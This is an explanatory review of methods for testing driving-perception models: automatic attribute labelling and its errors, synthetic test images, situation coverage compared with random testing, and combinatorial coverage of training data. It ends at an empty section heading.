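Some attribute values, such as the time, place and type of camera, can come from the recording. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), a position paper, proposes that every shared driving dataset should include searchable metadata on location, sensors, weather and scene type, but nobody has tested the proposal yet. Metadata for a whole drive can be wrong for a single frame, such as when a car on a rainy trip passes through a tunnel, and it can't show how much of a pedestrian is hidden.

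In a simulator, a program can derive an image's labels from the scene description. Mozumder and colleagues used 10,885 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, each with a graph of the objects in the scene and their relations. If the graph shows that the camera car is in lane 1, that lane 2 is to the left of lane 1 and that car 17 is in lane 2, a program can work out that car 17 is in the lane to the left. These labels may not match what is visible in the image, because the list of objects in a scene may include a car that a lorry hides from the camera.

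The easiest way to match photographs to attributes is to ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words. Mozumder and colleagues asked one a yes-or-no question for each attribute, such as whether the animal in the picture has feathers. Ünal and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo on their 232 road concepts. Because each image had only one label, they could measure recall (the share of images with a concept for which the model reports it) but not precision (the share of the model's reports that are correct). A tester who sorts images into cells needs to know both.

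### Why most images labelled foggy can be clear

Suppose 2% of 10,000 images are foggy and a labeller is right 95% of the time on both foggy and clear images.

| | Labelled foggy | Labelled clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly foggy | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Truly clear | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The labeller finds 95% of the foggy images, but only 190 (28%) of the 680 images it labels foggy are actually foggy. Clear images are so common that a 5% error rate on them produces more false labels than there are foggy images.

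This can hide a gap in coverage completely. If the dataset contained no foggy images, the same labeller would still mark about 500 images as foggy. Combinatorial coverage requires only one image per combination, so most pairs that include fog would probably count as covered.

False labels also make a weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose each image contains one pedestrian, and a detector misses 30% of them in fog and 5% in clear weather. Among the 680 images labelled foggy, it misses 57 pedestrians in real fog and about 25 in clear weather, so the measured miss rate for fog is 12% instead of 30%.

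For a rare value like fog, a person can remove the wrong labels by checking just the 680 images labelled foggy and keeping the 190 that are correct. This takes 7% of the work of checking the whole dataset and loses only ten foggy images.

### Searching for weak groups with imperfect labels

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a workflow that labels images automatically, searches attribute combinations for groups where a model does badly, and corrects for wrong labels. The workflow needs a test set, a list of attributes and the model's result on each object.

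1. **Labelling.** CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, chooses a value for each attribute. For driving images, the team first cut out each pedestrian so that CLIP would judge one person at a time. They removed very small pedestrians, whose attributes are hard even for people to judge.
2. **Search.** An algorithm called SliceLine goes through all single values and all pairs of values, and gives each group a score.
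3. **Correction.** People check 60 images per value to estimate the precision of the labels, and a formula uses this to estimate the true error rate in each group.
4. **Second search.** SliceLine runs again with the corrected error rates, and the workflow merges the two lists of weak groups.

With the settings the team used, the score of a group S in a dataset D is

score = 0.95 × (e_S − e_D) / e_D − 0.05 × (|D| − |S|) / |S|

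where e_S and e_D are the error rates in the group and in the whole dataset, and |S| and |D| are the numbers of objects. The second term penalizes small groups. A group with twice the average error rate that contains 10% of the objects scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A group with 1% of the objects needs more than six times the average error rate just to score above zero, and the search ignores anything smaller. The method is therefore suited to finding common weaknesses, and could easily pass over the rare combinations that coverage testing is meant to include.

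In its simplest form, the correction is

e_true = (e_L × q − e_N × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Here e_L is the error rate among images labelled with the value, e_N is the error rate among the other images, p is the label's precision, and q is the share of the other images that really lack the value. In the fog example, p = 0.279, q = 0.999, e_L = 0.120 and e_N = 0.050, so the formula gives 0.30, the detector's true miss rate in fog.

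In practice the estimate is less exact, because p comes from a small sample. With 60 images, p could easily be off by six percentage points. The corrected miss rate would be 37% if p were estimated at 0.22, and 26% if it were estimated at 0.34. When p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information about the attribute, and the workflow discards the group.

The formula also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the labeller's. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark, blurred figure, for example, is difficult for both. Their full formula has extra terms for correlated errors, but estimating them takes so much human work that the workflow leaves them out.

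### How well the correction worked

The team first tried the method on an artificial table with 200,000 rows, nine two-valued attributes and known weak groups. When more than 80% of the labels for a value were right, the search found nearly all the weak groups even without a correction. With the worst labels (10% to 40% right), it found only a few. The correction recovered most of the groups it had missed, but also produced some false alarms.

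The second trial used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 portraits with human labels for 40 attributes. It tested an image classifier that only had to recognize that each picture showed a person, and the classifier was right 94.44% of the time. Many of its errors were on pictures of people in hats, whom it often classified as an "artifact". The table compares error rates for three of these groups.

| Group | With CLIP labels | After correction | With human labels |
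|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

The uncorrected rates are all far too low. The correction brings the first two close to the rates with human labels, but makes the rate for people without beards too high. It also helps with ranking, since the top seven groups after correction include the six worst by the human labels. The portraits with the missing glasses came from a subset of CelebA, so these human labels probably contain errors as well.

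Next, the team examined three models that find pedestrians in road or railway images. The quality of CLIP's labels varied by attribute. When it labelled a pedestrian as male, it was right at least 94% of the time in all three datasets. Its precision for "young" was 69% in the Berkeley images, 56% in Cityscapes and 42% in RailSem19, a railway dataset. In Cityscapes, it recognized only 23% of the pedestrians in bright clothing.

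Labeling errors compound when a group is defined by two attribute values. Checking 60 images for every pair would take too long, so the team estimated each pair's precision by multiplying the precisions of its two values. In Cityscapes, the precision was 56% for "young" and 55% for "dark skin", so by this estimate only about 31% of the pedestrians with both labels actually have both attributes.

The next table shows the worst of the five top-ranked groups for each model.

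| Model and dataset | Share of pedestrians in the group | Corrected error in the group | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Berkeley | 14.2% | 22.1% | 5.7% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 9.2% | 10.5% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | 8.1% | 100% | 54% or 64% |

The overall errors follow from the differences that the paper reports, which are inconsistent for the railway model. That model's 100% error is also a corrected estimate, and the portraits showed that such estimates can be too high, so the model may not have missed every pedestrian in the group. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the weak groups of the first two models, and age was the main weakness of the third.

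Other tools search for weak groups by clustering images that a network represents similarly, so they don't need a list of attributes. They could find a weakness that nobody thought to list, but it can be hard to tell what the images in a cluster have in common. In the portrait trial, the top group from one such tool, DOMINO, contained 64% of the people the classifier had missed. A team couldn't do much with that group, but it would know which pictures to collect if the group were "women in hats".

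### Collecting the missing images

The most direct way to fill a gap is to photograph the missing combination. If the model fails on the photograph, the failure is real, although someone still has to check the label, since a photograph taken when fog was forecast may not show fog. Taking new photographs is slow and depends on luck, and some combinations are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car on an icy road.

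*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* suggests a common platform that would show which conditions are rare across all datasets, so that research groups could contribute what is missing. It argues that companies have little commercial reason to record roads in rural Southeast Asia.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025), would fill the gaps with synthetic images instead. Most of the team work at Bosch. They begin with a trained model and generate test images for combinations of conditions, covering larger combinations only where safety depends on them. The model passes under a set of conditions o if

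P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

which means that its score s reaches the target τ with a probability of at least 1 − α. If there are too few images to tell, the team calls this a data gap. If the images clearly show that the model falls short, it is a confirmed performance gap. In the second stage, they generate training images for the gaps, mix them with real ones, retrain the model and test it again.

The abstract mentions improved performance, but the article only describes a concept and reports no experiments. The retrained model may learn what the generator's images look like and so do better on the synthetic test without doing better on the road. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), classifiers trained only on images from one generator, Flux-dev, were right on 95.5% of new images from that generator but only 19.3% of real photographs. Bosch's method should suffer less from this problem because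 it also trains on real images. Still, a team using this loop would need real foggy images to show that it had fixed a weakness in fog.

### Generating images from a requirement

In their experiments, Mozumder and colleagues start from a requirement with a condition and a correct response. One example, based on Virginia's traffic code, forbids a driving model to accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The condition is a combination of attribute values, so each generated image comes with a rule for judging the model's output.

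They first tried putting the condition into a prompt for Flux, a text-to-image model. The results looked plausible, but the camera height changed from image to image and some cars drove in the wrong direction. So for each requirement they selected the training images that met the condition and used them to fine-tune Flux, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Because the method needs matching images to learn from, it can produce many more images for a cell that has a few, but it can't fill an empty cell.

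Across 19 requirements for handwritten digits, portraits and driving scenes, 91.9% of the generated images met the condition. The driving scenes averaged 82.3%, and the lowest figure for a single requirement was 65%. These percentages come from classifiers, which make mistakes. The team inspected eight images for that lowest requirement, including four that the classifiers had rejected, and seven of the eight clearly showed the car in the correct lane.

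The team then ran the models on 1,000 generated images per requirement. In ten cases where more than 10% of the tests failed, people examined 30 of the failures to check whether the image met the condition. The paper reports false positive rates below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests, including those that the model passed. For example, one requirement was that the car should accelerate at a green light if there is no vehicle within 10 metres ahead. About 11.3% of the tests failed, and all 30 failures that people examined were false positives, because a vehicle was close in front and the model was right not to accelerate. The reported rate for this requirement was still only 11.3%.

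The generator had apparently not learned the concept of distance. After the team removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead, only one test in 1,000 failed, and the image in that test did not meet the condition either.

Another requirement, to slow down for a red or yellow light, led to many failures on images that did meet the condition. The light was red but far down the road. The requirement was at fault because it lacked an attribute for the distance to the light.

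### Invalid images among the failures

Editing an existing photograph changes less than generating a new one, but an edit can remove something the test needs. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports how people judged images altered by a language model and an image generator. In a random sample of 300 pictures for a classification task, they found only one that no longer showed the original object. For driving scenes, they also checked whether the pedestrians were still there. They agreed on an answer in 13 cases, and the pedestrians remained in 11 of those (84.6%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 55% to 98%.

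If an edit erases a pedestrian but its bounding box stays in the annotation file, the test will record a miss when the detector correctly finds nobody. Even a few such images can account for a large share of the reported failures. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 edited images have lost their pedestrian, and the detector misses 3% of the pedestrians in the other 980. The test records 20 false misses and about 29 real ones, so about 40% of the reported failures are invalid.

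Searching specifically for failures makes this worse, because almost any model will misclassify an unreadable image. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two people judged generated digits that a classifier had got wrong, and accepted 11 of 25 (44%). When the generator had to stay closer to typical images, the share rose to 80% at the best setting. The study was small and the task simple, but the results suggest that testers should check the validity of the images that cause failures, and not rely on a validity rate for all generated images.

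*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has people judge whether an image still shows the original class and how realistic it is. They can also answer "unsure", and a high number of these answers suggests the images are too strange to be useful tests.

Automatic scores are a weak substitute for this. A common one, Kernel Inception Distance (KID), measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set. Mozumder and colleagues' digits and driving scenes, generated with fine-tuning, scored as much more realistic than those from Flux alone. But the reference images for the driving scenes came from CARLA, so a good score means that the scenes look like the simulator's images. *TestifAI* (2026) also found that images with equal KID scores could be either easy to identify or unrecognizable.

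### Would the model fail on a real image?

A synthetic image can have every attribute on the list and still mislead testers. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something simulated or synthetic and its real counterpart, which can change the verdict of an individual test. *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022), a paper on drones, divides the gap into two parts. The appearance gap is the difference in how things look, such as the texture of skin or wet asphalt. The content gap is the difference in which objects are in the scene and how they are arranged. A better renderer can narrow the appearance gap but not the content gap, because it doesn't add missing objects such as pushchairs and scaffolding.

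Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing path planning may still be unsuitable for testing perception. A planner may need only a pedestrian's position, while a detector has to find the pedestrian in the image.

Testing on synthetic images can make a model look worse than it is. *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests models that reason across several images, found that synthetic scenes were generally harder for them than real ones, possibly because the scenes were unlike the models' training data. Some had green marble backgrounds or a rubber duck as big as a remote control. Synthetic images made classifiers trained on Flux images look better than they were, so testers can't assume that synthetic results are always wrong in the same direction.

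*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a closer comparison. The researchers had a vision-language model describe 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the descriptions to image generators. A neural network could easily tell the generated images from the photographs, which people find hard. Across the models they tested, the error on synthetic images was still at least a rough guide to the error on real ones. These models had learned only from synthetic images, so the result may not hold for a detector trained on real roads. If it does, synthetic tests would be more useful for deciding which cells to investigate first than for estimating a miss rate.

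Testers can remove part of the gap by comparing synthetic images with each other. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of driving tests in CARLA, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so that a difference in results is due to the deliberate change. The paper does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

The same idea works for a single attribute. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in real clear images, 12% in simulated clear scenes and 20% when the tester adds fog to those scenes. Comparing simulated fog with real clear weather would make fog appear to add 15 percentage points to the miss rate, but 7 of those points appear without any fog. The other 8 are a better estimate of fog's effect if the simulator draws fog realistically. The 190 real foggy photographs from the labelling example would be enough for a first check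 of that, before the team relies on the simulator for combinations it has never photographed.

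## What is situation coverage, and does it find more faults than random testing?

Situation coverage is the share of a defined set of external situations in which testers have tried the system. It extends the idea of covering combinations to whole vehicles and robots, whose actions affect what they sense next. If a car brakes, everything its camera sees afterwards changes, whereas a detector tested on stored images gets the same next image whether or not it found the pedestrian in the current one.

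Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed the measure in *Situation coverage* and expected experiments to show that it finds faults efficiently. Researchers at the University of York, where two of the three worked, have since compared it with random testing several times. Their results are mostly disappointing, and are more believable because these researchers support the method.

### Sixty boxes to tick

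A situation is a starting state and the rules for how the things in it move and react. Testers build situations from components such as terrain, weather, other road users and the robot's task.

The 2015 proposal gives an example for a self-driving car. If roads can leave a junction only to the north, east, south or west, there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 junction shapes, from a dead end to a crossroads. The car can meet four types of road user: a car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. If the tests must include each shape and each type once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover, but if they must include each type at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60 combinations. A test set that includes 45 of the 60 combinations has 75% coverage.

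Testers also need a rule for when a situation counts as covered. Alexander and colleagues prefer to watch the run and count "lorry at a crossroads" only if the car has to react to a lorry at the crossroads. Testers could instead count it whenever the map contains both, but the lorry might stay far from the car for the whole run. Watching the run is more convincing, but it makes coverage harder to plan because nobody knows in advance where the car and the lorry will meet.

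### What code and requirements leave out

Suppose a delivery robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads. Tests on all three could execute every line of its code without revealing that it has no code for handling snow. Testing every written requirement would also miss this if the requirements left out snow. A list of situations is based on the outside world, so it may include snow even if the programmers never thought of it.

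Testers can then judge the result by a very general requirement, such as not hitting anyone, which avoids much of the difficulty of specifying the right answer for each test. They can also discover that a detailed requirement is wrong when a robot follows its specification exactly and still crashes.

Situation coverage also differs from covering scripted scenarios, because a situation fixes only the starting conditions, while a script fixes the whole sequence of events. If the robot swerves, the other vehicles react to the swerve, which may lead to events that no script would have included.

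### Doubts in the original proposal

Alexander and colleagues are cautious about how much confidence a high coverage percentage justifies. Treating two situations as one box relies on the uniformity assumption, and they argue that a safety case needs a theory to support that assumption, perhaps based on past accidents or on an abstract model of how robots work.

A test set could fill all 60 boxes and still miss a serious bug. For example, a car that ignores the length of lorries might cause a collision only when the lorry comes from the north, the car comes from the east and both turn at the same moment. The boxes don't record direction or timing. A program that generates tests only to fill boxes may produce especially undemanding ones, so the proposal suggests filling each box perhaps ten times with different details, and never relying on situation coverage alone.

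*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that simple and relevant coverage criteria cannot be defined for autonomous vehicles. It also argues that random testing cannot provide enough evidence, however many simulated miles a manufacturer reports.

### A simple car on random maps

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, made the first comparison. They used MASON, a Java simulation library, to simulate a car that searches a road network for a target while avoiding parked and moving cars. Three distances described each situation: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the previous junction to the target. Each distance had six levels, giving 6^3 = 216 cells.

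The researchers deliberately put errors into the car's software and checked which ones the tests revealed, a method called fault seeding. They chose seven relatively easy-to-trigger faults from a set of 20. One halved the distance at which the car could see road markings, and another made it look for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking.

The guided method generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell in an empty cell. It ran each of these maps seven times, once per fault. The random method ran every map it generated, also seven times, until it had used as much computing time as the guided method. The team repeated the comparison five times.

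| Average result | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | 80% | 36% |
| Different faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Hawkins and Alexander describe this as a very slight advantage for coverage, but it depends on how one counts. Random maps were quicker to run, so more of them fit into the same computing time. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map gives about 980 detections for the random method and 860 for the guided one.

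More than half of the difference per map comes from the two faults that affect overtaking. Guided maps had longer journeys, so the car probably overtook more often. A tester could perhaps get the same benefit by generating longer random journeys, without measuring coverage.

The car also had at least one accident in about a third of runs with no seeded fault. When a seeded fault was active, accidents that would have happened anyway were still attributed to it in the log, even if the fault was harmless. This makes both methods look better than they were and could hide a difference between them.

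### Two cars at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to the more realistic CARLA simulator. Their car used a camera and a neural network to detect another car at a T-junction, and braked if that car was too close. The two cars' paths could conflict in 12 ways. Eight other components, including fog, rain, standing water and road friction, each had six values.

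The guided method counted how often it had used each value and favoured the least-used ones. The team ran 100 simulations per method for each of three faults seeded in the settings that turn the network's output into a decision to brake. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Seeded fault | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Accepts a detection only at 0.95 confidence or higher | 58 | 69 |
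| Ignores cars too far from the centre of the image | 51 | 54 |
| Brakes only when the other car is extremely close | 37 | 40 |

Random testing had more collisions with every fault, but even the largest gap, 69 against 58, could be due to chance with 100 runs each.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find. They kept the junction and the varied weather but made the faults milder. One milder fault raised the car's confidence threshold for accepting detections from the normal 0.70 to 0.80, whereas the earlier fault had raised it to 0.95. They expected the guided method to do better, but again it had no advantage.

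Their results were also noisy. They did three sets of runs without seeded faults but do not say how many runs each set had. In one set, random testing had far more failures than guided testing. With the late-braking fault, guided testing recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Braking later is unlikely to make a car safer, so chance variation was probably at least as large as the effect of this fault.

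### Why random testing did as well

In the CARLA experiments, random testing had probably covered all the individual values. If it chose the 12 path conflicts equally often, the chance that 100 runs would miss any of them is about 0.2%. Neither method could cover all the complete combinations, because there are 12 × 6^8, or about 20 million. The guided method could therefore add little except a more even spread of runs. Because the guided method did not target pairs or triples of values, these experiments provide little evidence about t-way testing.

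Tahir and Alexander argue that spreading runs evenly across path conflicts still makes the estimated failure rate for each conflict more reliable. The benefit is small here, because 100 runs give each conflict only about eight. If three of eight runs fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

In the first experiment, by contrast, random testing covered less than half as many cells as the guided method but still found every fault, because the faults were too common for extra coverage to matter. If a fault causes an accident in 10% of random situations, 100 random tests have a more than 99.99% chance of revealing it. The faults in CARLA were common too, even the milder ones, because a wrong confidence threshold applies at every junction and in all weather. None of the experiments seeded a fault that needed a rare combination of conditions, the kind that coverage should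 help most to find.

Suppose instead that a fault appears in only one of the MASON experiment's 216 cells, and that one random map in 1,000 falls in that cell. The random method, which runs 218 maps, would find the fault about 20% of the time. The guided method would almost certainly find it, because it checks 20,000 maps and runs the first one that falls in the empty cell. This works because checking a map takes much less computation than running it, and it requires components that single out the dangerous situations.

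The components were not always well chosen. Hawkins and Alexander picked their three distances mostly because they were easy to implement. None of these distances showed whether the car had to overtake, although two of the faults depended on it. In CARLA, collisions became more common as standing water increased but varied little with road friction. Covering every level of friction therefore reveals little about a car that fails mostly because of perception errors.

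Less demanding tests can even produce higher coverage. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians who ranged from random walkers to planners that tried to get in the car's way. When there were few pedestrians, the more deliberate ones produced lower situation coverage because they caused a near-collision sooner, which ended the test before more situations could occur. The study did not record whether the car passed the tests, so it does not show whether coverage is related to faults.

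### A robot arm and a drone

*SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) applied situation coverage to a robot arm that carries metal parts from a bench to a welder and shares its workspace, called the cell, with a person. The situation components came from a safety analysis and included "the arm is moving" and "something is obstructing the cell".

The study compared random testing with five guided searches, giving each 1,000 simulated runs. All six methods triggered all five monitored dangerous events and covered between 54% and 55% of the pairs of component states. Some of the missing pairs were impossible, such as a person being at the bench and the welder at once. The comparison did not directly test whether coverage finds faults, because the guided searches looked for safety problems instead of new situations and no faults were seeded. The simulations did show that the arm could reach outside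 its cell and hit the operator, and that the safety analysis had missed some causes of danger.

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tests a drone that surveys a simulated mine. It defines situations by five components with two values each (lighting, for example, is either default or total darkness), which gives 2^5 = 32 situations. Proma, Hodge and Alexander seeded three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting a person, and each led to a breach of a safety requirement. SCALOFT generated its situations at random and only recorded which ones it had covered, and the experiment did not compare it with another method. The experiment therefore shows that the approach is feasible, but not that it is more effective than others.

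A follow-up, *Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026), compared random situations with situations that had a high estimated risk, such as dark, narrow tunnels. Each method was used to test five faulty versions of the drone's control software, with ten runs per version. Random situations exposed the fault in 12 of 50 runs (24%), and high-risk situations exposed it in 48 of 50 (96%).

This difference is far too large to be chance, but it supports targeting high-risk situations rather than covering the whole space, because the method deliberately skipped every situation with a risk score of 0.7 or less. The paper also reports no control runs with the correct software in the same high-risk situations. In the 2025 study, the drone hit a bar in total darkness without any seeded fault, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened without the seeded fault.

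### From a whole vehicle to its detector

Collisions are a poor measure of perception failures. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector misses her in ten frames, then finds her in time for the car to brake, the car passes the test despite those failures. Collisions can also happen without a perception failure. In one run that Tahir and Alexander describe, the other car suddenly turned into the test car, and no detector could have prevented the crash.

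One situation can also include several combinations of image attributes. As the pedestrian steps out, for example, she goes from hidden to partly hidden to fully visible. A team could therefore cover every situation on its list without knowing which combinations of occlusion, distance and contrast its detector had been tested on.

The CARLA experiments are the closest to perception, but their faults were in the settings around the neural network, and the network stayed the same. A trained network can have its own weaknesses, perhaps in detecting cyclists in fog, and these may depend on rare combinations of attributes, unlike a wrong threshold. The lack of an advantage in CARLA therefore doesn't show that covering attribute combinations is useless for testing a detector. The MASON result is a more general reason for caution, because more than doubling the coverage there revealed no additional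 faults.

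## Does covering attribute combinations reveal or predict model failures?

In the seeded-fault experiments, researchers put errors into the software around a network. Other studies test trained networks directly. They provide evidence on whether tests built from combinations of attribute values expose failures and, separately, on whether a model makes more errors on combinations missing from its training data.

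Covering attribute combinations could reveal failures without predicting them, and vice versa. For example, a detector might miss cyclists in fog at night despite training on thousands of such images. A test that includes the combination would reveal this weakness, but comparing the training and test sets would not predict it.

### Tests that combine several changes

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) applied pairwise testing to three networks that predict a car's steering angle from camera images. The networks came from a competition run by Udacity, an online school, and are now mostly of historical interest.

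The team chose 19 images with different steering angles and altered them in seven ways: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and shift. Each alteration had ten settings. For each image, they kept only the settings that, on their own, changed every network's output by at most 2.5 degrees. They then used ACTS to cover all pairs of the remaining settings, which gave 2,046 tests in total.

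In one measure, they counted a failure whenever the three networks disagreed by more than a threshold. Adding up the counts for all 19 images gives a failure rate of 85% at a threshold of 2.5 degrees, 58% at 5 degrees and 32% at 7.5 degrees.

These rates are weak evidence about combinations, because the networks sometimes disagreed even on unaltered images. In the team's worked example, the networks' answers for the original image differ by 5.3 degrees, so that image would fail at the two lower thresholds.

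The team also compared each network's answer for an altered image with its answer for the original, which avoids that problem. For one image, one network failed 95 of 121 tests and another failed 29. But a test could apply up to seven alterations at once. If each moved the answer by 2.5 degrees in the same direction, together they would move it 17.5 degrees without interacting. The study also had no random tests for comparison, so it shows that altered images can make these networks fail, but not that covering pairs is a good way to choose the alterations.

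Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, vary the content of the scene instead. In their method, PromptAttack, experts list attributes and values, and a covering array selects combinations. A template turns each combination into a prompt for a text-to-image model, which generates many images of it. The method then ranks the combinations by

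median of (1 − probability the classifier gives to the correct class)

The median prevents a few badly generated images from skewing the result. In one example with 400 images per combination, older classifiers recognized most minivans in an ordinary setting. In certain other settings, one classifier misclassified minivans as snowplows much more often, another as pickups and a third as police vans.

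To test PromptAttack, the team also built a benchmark of CLIP-based classifiers with known errors. They report that the method identified these errors with high accuracy. This is better evidence than a count of failures, but it depends on the image generator. If more than half of the images for a rare combination don't clearly show a minivan, the median will be wrong too.

### What a passing test set leaves behind

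Counting the failures that a test set misses requires running every combination. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four models that answer questions about images. They made five kinds of change to the images, such as blur, and five to the wording of the questions, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions.

One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. It got 155 of these questions (29%) wrong under at least one combination of changes, although it failed only 0.5% of the combined tests on the 540 questions. In one case, the model correctly answered "black" when the picture was slightly blurred and when the question contained characters that looked like scanning errors. With both changes, it answered "brown". It answered the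 same question correctly in all 25 tests that combined two changes at full strength.

Wan and Wang could use their full results to work out what smaller test sets would have found. Their pairwise arrays use four attributes: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. The table shows the share of affected questions that 25 combined tests per question would find.

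| Model | Affected questions | Random | Pairwise array | Strongest changes first | Order learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 117 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 170 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays found more failures than random tests for every model, but part of this advantage may come from how the procedure replaced duplicate inputs. About 42% of the nominal inputs duplicated others, because some changes have no effect, such as a typing-error setting that happens to alter no words. When an array included a duplicate, the procedure skipped it and eventually filled the gap with the strongest combination still untested.

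Starting with the strongest changes worked better still, and for every model it beat the best of 64 different arrays. An array spreads its tests across mild and strong changes, while failures are more common among the strong ones. The most effective order started with the combinations on which the other three models had failed most often, but this is practical only for a team that already has those models' full results.

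The share of accepted questions that still fail somewhere is probably more useful to a developer. The published figures imply that about 16% of the questions that passed a 25-test pairwise array would still fail elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL, and 13% for Qwen3-VL. Starting with the strongest changes lowers these shares to 12% and 10%. Even 100 tests, covering every combination of two equally strong changes, leave 8% and 7%.

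These failures are mostly repeatable. When the researchers reran the tests that the two Qwen models had failed, the models failed about 90% of them again, but they failed fewer than 1% of the matched tests they had previously passed. The researchers also reviewed 71 failures themselves and judged 57 to be valid. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

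### Do gaps in the training data predict errors?

*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) partly to predict how well a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. An overlapping team had presented an example in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020). They trained a network on about 22,000 aerial images of southern California to recognize whether an image contains a plane, then tested it on about 10,000 from the north of the state.

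The attributes were 12 colour measurements, each divided into three ranges. Pairing each range with "plane" or "no plane" gives 72 combinations. Of the 67 combinations in the northern images, eight (12%) were missing from the southern ones, and all eight involved planes, such as planes in dark images. Of the 60 in the southern images, only one (2%) was missing from the northern ones. The network's accuracy in the north was 93%, below the team's target of 98%.

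This single pair of datasets can't show that accuracy falls as SDCC rises, so the team also moved the northern images with unfamiliar five-way combinations into the training set and tested on the remaining northern images. Adding 146 images selected by combinations that included the class gave 96% accuracy, and adding 157 selected by combinations that ignored the class gave 97%. Adding the same number of random images gave 95% in each case.

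However, moving these images also made the test easier. At 95% accuracy, a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 images. If all 146 images were among those errors, removing them would raise accuracy to 96.4% without any new learning. The easier test could explain the whole gain in the first comparison and much of it in the second. A fair comparison would use the same northern test images for every network.

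In a 2022 study of handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, on which it reached 99% accuracy. They then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotations.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from the rotated digits | Rotated pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
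| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Accuracy is 95% at 15 degrees, 27% at 60 and 20% at 75, but the share of combinations that are new to the model (last column) is 7% at all three angles. Testers would expect that share to matter. Only the share of training pairs missing from the test images rises steadily as accuracy falls. That could be just because both change with the angle, as would almost anything else that depends on rotation.

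The link is clearer for individual images. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the images whose pairs all appeared in training and on 18% of the others. It did better on the first group at every angle. Images with missing pairs were therefore harder, but about three-quarters of the errors at 45 degrees were on images with no missing pairs.

The team found no correlation between coverage and error without one of the four attributes. This attribute came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, which the team used to place the images on a map with 25 regions. A region of this map isn't a property that people can name, so the experiment offers little support for predicting errors from labels such as weather and occlusion.

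The digit and plane experiments also gave conflicting results about what to add to the training data. When the team fine-tuned the network on a random sample of rotated digits, mixing in images with missing pairs made it less accurate, but selecting images from the regions of the map where those images fell helped. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* reported mixed results on tabular data. Its coverage-weighted method performed best in six trials, and an established method, query by committee, performed best in seven.

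### An attempt to repair the link

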